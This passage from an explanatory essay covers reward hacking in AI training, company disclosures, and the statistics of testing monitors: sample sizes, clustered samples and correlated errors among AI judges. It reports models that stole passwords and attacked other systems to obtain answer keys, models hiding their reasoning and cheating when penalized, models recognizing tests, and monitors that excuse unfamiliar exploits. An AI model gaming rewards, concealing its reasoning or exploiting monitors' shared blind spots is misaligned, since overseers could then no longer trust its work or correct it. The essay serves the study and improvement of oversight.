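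A newer experiment with a larger share of real training material supports the same conclusion. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's own environments that they knew were exploitable. In simulated tests, the model then stole passwords and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key, which it had never done before this training. It behaved well when there was no obvious grader, so ordinary behavioural tests showed little sign of the problem. Fixing the 80 environments afterwards would stop the model from earning more reward by exploiting them, but would not undo what it had already learned.

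Anthropic has also tried to limit the damage from exploits it fails to catch. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the environment is allowed, so that it does not learn to associate cheating with breaking instructions. Rogero reports that this worked better than retraining on human feedback, but that later research found gaps and nobody fully understands why it works. Developers can also penalize a model whenever its written reasoning reveals an exploit, but Baker and colleagues found that this can teach the model to hide its reasoning and keep cheating.

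The faults in the verifier still need repair, and those that affect many tasks matter most when copies share weights. *MiMo-V2.6* combines such repairs with training examples based on exploits the developers had already seen. The developers report that the examples improved the model's behaviour, but they still screened the environments and audited runs throughout training.

### What companies choose to publish

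Users could see the flattery and the goblins, so OpenAI had a reason to explain them publicly. Nobody outside Anthropic could have seen Mythos Preview's notes to a reviewer. A company that reports nothing about its training may have had fewer exploits, looked less carefully or decided not to publish, and outsiders cannot tell which. Anthropic appears often in this evidence partly because it has published so much, and counting incidents by company would penalize it for publishing.

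Disclosures also come in clusters. The attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found incidents it had missed. The number of known cases therefore rose in the summer of 2026 partly because companies were looking for them, so the rise does not measure how much more often models were cheating.

Companies also have an interest in how they explain the cases. Anthropic says its released models are unlikely to behave like the one trained on the 80 environments, and cites its investment in monitoring as a major reason. It tested several of them in the same simulations, and none behaved as badly. But Claude models had taken unauthorized actions in real tests that inspired some of the simulations, and Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Ulurmak and Kurban accept a system card as an authoritative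 source for what a company says it tested, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another.

Outside evaluators depend on the companies as well. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

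The published delays probably understate how long exploits last. They range from a few days for GPT-4o to more than two months for OpenAI's internal system, but they cover only exploits that have been discovered, and the longest-lasting ones may still be in use. METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models appear to misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

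## Tests of monitors: sample sizes and shared blind spots

A company that finds no exploit in a sample of runs can calculate how common one could still be. If an exploit occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that n random runs contain none of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the company needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3 / p.

This comes to about 300 runs for an exploit that occurs in 1% of them and about 3,000 for one that occurs in 0.1%. The calculation assumes that the monitor detects every exploit in the sample. A monitor that detects half of them needs twice as many runs, and a larger sample doesn't help if the monitor can never detect a certain trick.

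### What a sample represents

Copies share a policy, so 3,000 test runs are as informative about a million copies as about a thousand. But the test tasks must resemble those in use, and tests can miss an exploit that only rare inputs trigger. Suppose a model always exploits one outdated testing program, which appears in 1 task in 10,000. A company that runs 3,000 different tasks has a 26% chance of including at least one of these tasks. If it runs 100 tasks 30 times each, the chance is 1%.

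OpenAI has tried to solve this problem by taking test tasks from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cut off past ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a new model write the next response. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Even so, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

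Realism can matter more than sample size. In "calculator hacking," a model uses a browsing tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate in real use was 35.2. Williams and colleagues think the prediction was off mainly because the test environment differed from the live one.

A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost all the tasks in traditional evaluations. Tests can also miss failures that occur during long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a long-running model that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's existing tests had not captured these failures, and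 it paused access to the model.

Surveys of workers have a different weakness, because workers' tactics cluster by place and group. The log-offs at Reagan National, for instance, had no known counterpart at the region's other large airports, so a thousand interviews in one city are poor evidence about the next. A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965, and that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies to AI judges, gives the number of independent observations that a clustered sample is worth:

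effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

Here n is the total number of people, m the number from each city, and ρ the correlation between two people in the same city. If ρ is 0.3, interviewing 500 drivers in each of two cities gives about as much information as 7 independent interviews, while interviewing 20 in each of 50 cities gives about as much as 150. For AI copies, the groups are tasks instead of cities, so running 100 tasks 30 times each was a poor test for the rare trigger.

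### Clues from copies with the same weights

Drivers planning a joint log-off leave recruitment messages, and a driver who refuses to join can tell the company about the plan. An exploit in the weights leaves no such messages, and a copy that happens to solve its task honestly can't report the others because it has no information about their runs.

The company also has no unaffected group to use for comparison, whereas a gig platform can use its drivers at other locations. If every copy has the same tendency to cheat, none of them stands out.

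But shared weights also make an exploit easier to recognize when someone compares many runs. Forty copies given the same faulty test may write nearly identical code, which a program can group. OpenAI uses this approach on ChatGPT conversations. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, consider whether the model caused it, and sort the results into common themes.

If an exploit arrives with new weights, its rate should also jump when the version changes. If the rate rises from 1% to 3%, a company needs about 770 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% with the same chance takes about 7,800 runs of each.

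A jump can have other causes, such as new instructions or a change in what users ask for. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehaviour in ChatGPT often varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. The company can remove most of this variation by running the same tasks on both versions. For behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

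Outsiders can also make such comparisons with public data. OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection and had five of its models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write new final responses. Estimates from these responses were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. OpenAI had expected the older conversations to miss some current failures because people now use AI differently.

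Replaying tasks on an older model can't reveal an exploit that both versions have. Still, platforms can't run even this test on their drivers, because drivers who have learned a tactic can't repeat an earlier shift without knowing it.

### How well monitors recognize exploits

All of these methods require a monitor that can tell an exploit from honest work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested this on 154 hard programming problems. Agents could read and edit some of the tests, and the researchers hid the rest. Seven language models then judged 308 solutions, 12 of which people had confirmed as reward hacking.

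On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. The much older GPT-3.5 missed four exploits. On the few problems where the tests rejected valid answers, every judge missed at least two, though some of those cases are debatable.

Twelve exploits are too few to estimate a judge's miss rate precisely. By the same calculation as for runs, a judge that caught all 12 could still miss up to 22% of exploits. Human reviewers also looked mainly at solutions that an automatic method had flagged, so an exploit that every method missed would usually have counted as honest.

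Hidden tests added little. They failed some honest solutions that had a small bug, and three solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every visible and hidden test with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem.

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of 5,021 cases from six public collections. They asked six language models with no special training how likely each case was to be reward hacking. The two best models with complete results were right about 93% of the time. The share of honest cases wrongly flagged ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano.

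The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two collections of long runs with tools than on the others, and the share of exploits they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. These two collections also differed in their tasks and in how people had labelled them, so length may not fully explain the gap. But many coding agents now do long runs with tools, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to how monitors would perform in practice.

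Even a 2.2% false alarm rate is high when exploits are rare, for the same reason that a good detector of log-offs could flag many innocent drivers. If 1 run in 1,000 contains an exploit and the monitor catches 90% of them, only about 1 flag in 25 is correct. If the exploits all use the same trick, a reviewer who groups the flagged runs may still notice it quickly. But the false alarms may also form groups if the monitor keeps flagging the same harmless action.

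### An exploit that a good monitor excused

Honest failures are the hardest cases for a monitor, because a model that makes mistakes can also get a better score than its work deserves. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task to separate honest failure from cheating. An agent had to reconcile four orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without doing the work.

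A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, attempted the task 60 times. It tried to cheat in 14 runs and failed honestly in 35. Kezendirane then gave the runs to several monitors, with these results:

| Monitor | Cheating runs caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt naming the two ways to cheat | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt defining cheating by its effect on the score | 4 | 0 |
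| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompt defining cheating by its effect on the score | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Changing the small monitor's prompt only replaced false alarms with misses. Gemini did better, and the rules did best because Kezendirane had written them specifically for these two exploits.

Kezendirane then tested an exploit that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. The agent added orders from outside the task to its list and completed them. An agent that has finished two of four orders scores 50%, but if it adds and finishes two easy orders, it has completed four of six and scores 67%. Gemini flagged none of the 25 new runs with this trick. It usually noticed the extra work, which it mentioned in 82 of 100 explanations written under various prompts. But it treated the runs as incomplete work, even when its instructions defined manipulation as raising the score without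 real progress.

The small monitor flagged all 25, and none of 25 honest runs with the same number of unfinished orders. But every flag came with a false explanation, that the agent had removed required orders. Such a monitor may work as an alarm, but a reviewer who checked its explanation against the log would probably dismiss the flag.

All 25 runs came from one script, so they are evidence about one trick, not about unfamiliar exploits in general. They do show why a shared exploit is dangerous when a monitor misjudges it, because Gemini would probably have excused the trick in the next thousand runs too.

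Showing a monitor several runs side by side might help it detect exploits. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this on coding runs. According to Kezendirane, the side-by-side comparison raised the best model's detection score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, from 45% to 63%. The mix of honest and exploiting runs in each group mattered a great deal. If every copy uses the exploit, their runs provide no contrast, and the company needs runs from an older version or another model.

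### Three monitors that each miss 10%

A company can also add more monitors. Suppose it has three, each of which misses 10% of exploits, and a person reviews every run that at least one of them flags. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1% of exploits, which is 10 out of 10,000. If they all miss the same exploits, together they still miss 10%, or 1,000 out of 10,000, and two of the monitors add nothing.

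Language models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies.

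Kohli measured the effect on a panel of nine judges from seven model families. The judges labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Kish's formula, with the nine judges treated as a single cluster, then gives about 2.2 independent votes. The figure for human annotators was 5.8.

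All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. With errors this correlated, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

The best models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

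A copy of the same model usually gives the worst second opinion. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of numerical estimates, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for different models. Thirty answers from one model provided as much information as 1.1 independent answers.

None of these studies measured missed exploits, so their correlations may not carry over to monitors. As an illustration, take the 0.56 from Hossain and colleagues. Ghanem gives the rate at which two checks both miss a fault as the product of their miss rates plus the covariance. For monitors that each miss 10%, this is

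0.1 × 0.1 + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.06.

So 6% of exploits get past both monitors. If a third monitor has the same correlation with each of them, between 2.1% and 6% of exploits will get past all three, at least 20 times the rate expected if the monitors missed exploits independently.

The range is wide because correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails, as Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. Chen also tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.

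### What varied monitors add and cost

Using different models as judges reduces shared errors somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges, built from several models and different prompts, that labelled online shopping data. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but it still did better than any single judge.

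Adding weaker models to strong ones has mixed results. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, which made different mistakes. On general questions, the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On safety questions, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. In a majority vote, weak judges can outvote a strong one that is right. This can't happen if one flag is enough to trigger a review, but then each model's false alarms trigger reviews too.

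If three monitors each independently flag 2% of honest runs, and any single flag triggers a review, people have to review 5.9% of honest runs. Requiring two flags reduces this to about 0.1%, but raises the share of exploits missed from 0.1% to 2.8% if the monitors' misses are also independent. Running three similarly priced models also costs about three times as much as running one, and reviewers' time may cost more than the models.

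A different kind of check can cost less to run and be more independent. Ghanem argues that mathematical proofs and fixed analysis programs do not share a language model's blind spots for the faults they cover. In Kezendirane's test, Gemini and the two rules together caught all 14 known cases, with one false alarm in 35 honest failures. But both missed the added orders, because the rules did not cover that trick and Gemini did not classify it as cheating.

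Using people doesn't guarantee independence either. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

Comparing monitors' verdicts can't reveal errors they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* for judges that give numerical scores. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, it gets the same scores as an answer that really is two points better. Averaging cancels the errors that differ between judges but leaves the shared one, which a model in training can learn to exploit. Detecting the shared error requires an outside check, such as an exact test of the answer.

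A company can check for shared blind spots by planting known exploits in ordinary runs. If it plants 100 and each of three monitors misses 10%, all three will rarely miss the same exploit when their errors are independent, but will all miss about 10 when they have the same blind spots. Hossain and colleagues also recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples.

Planted exploits may be easier to recognize than a model's own, especially if the monitor resembles the model it is checking. Ghanem proposes dividing a monitor's miss rate on the model's own exploits by its miss rate on planted ones. If the monitor misses 40% of the model's own exploits and 10% of the planted ones, its real miss rate is four times what the planted test suggests. To calculate this ratio, people have to find the model's own exploits without the monitor's help. If 1% of runs contain one, they have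 to read about 10,000 runs to collect 100.
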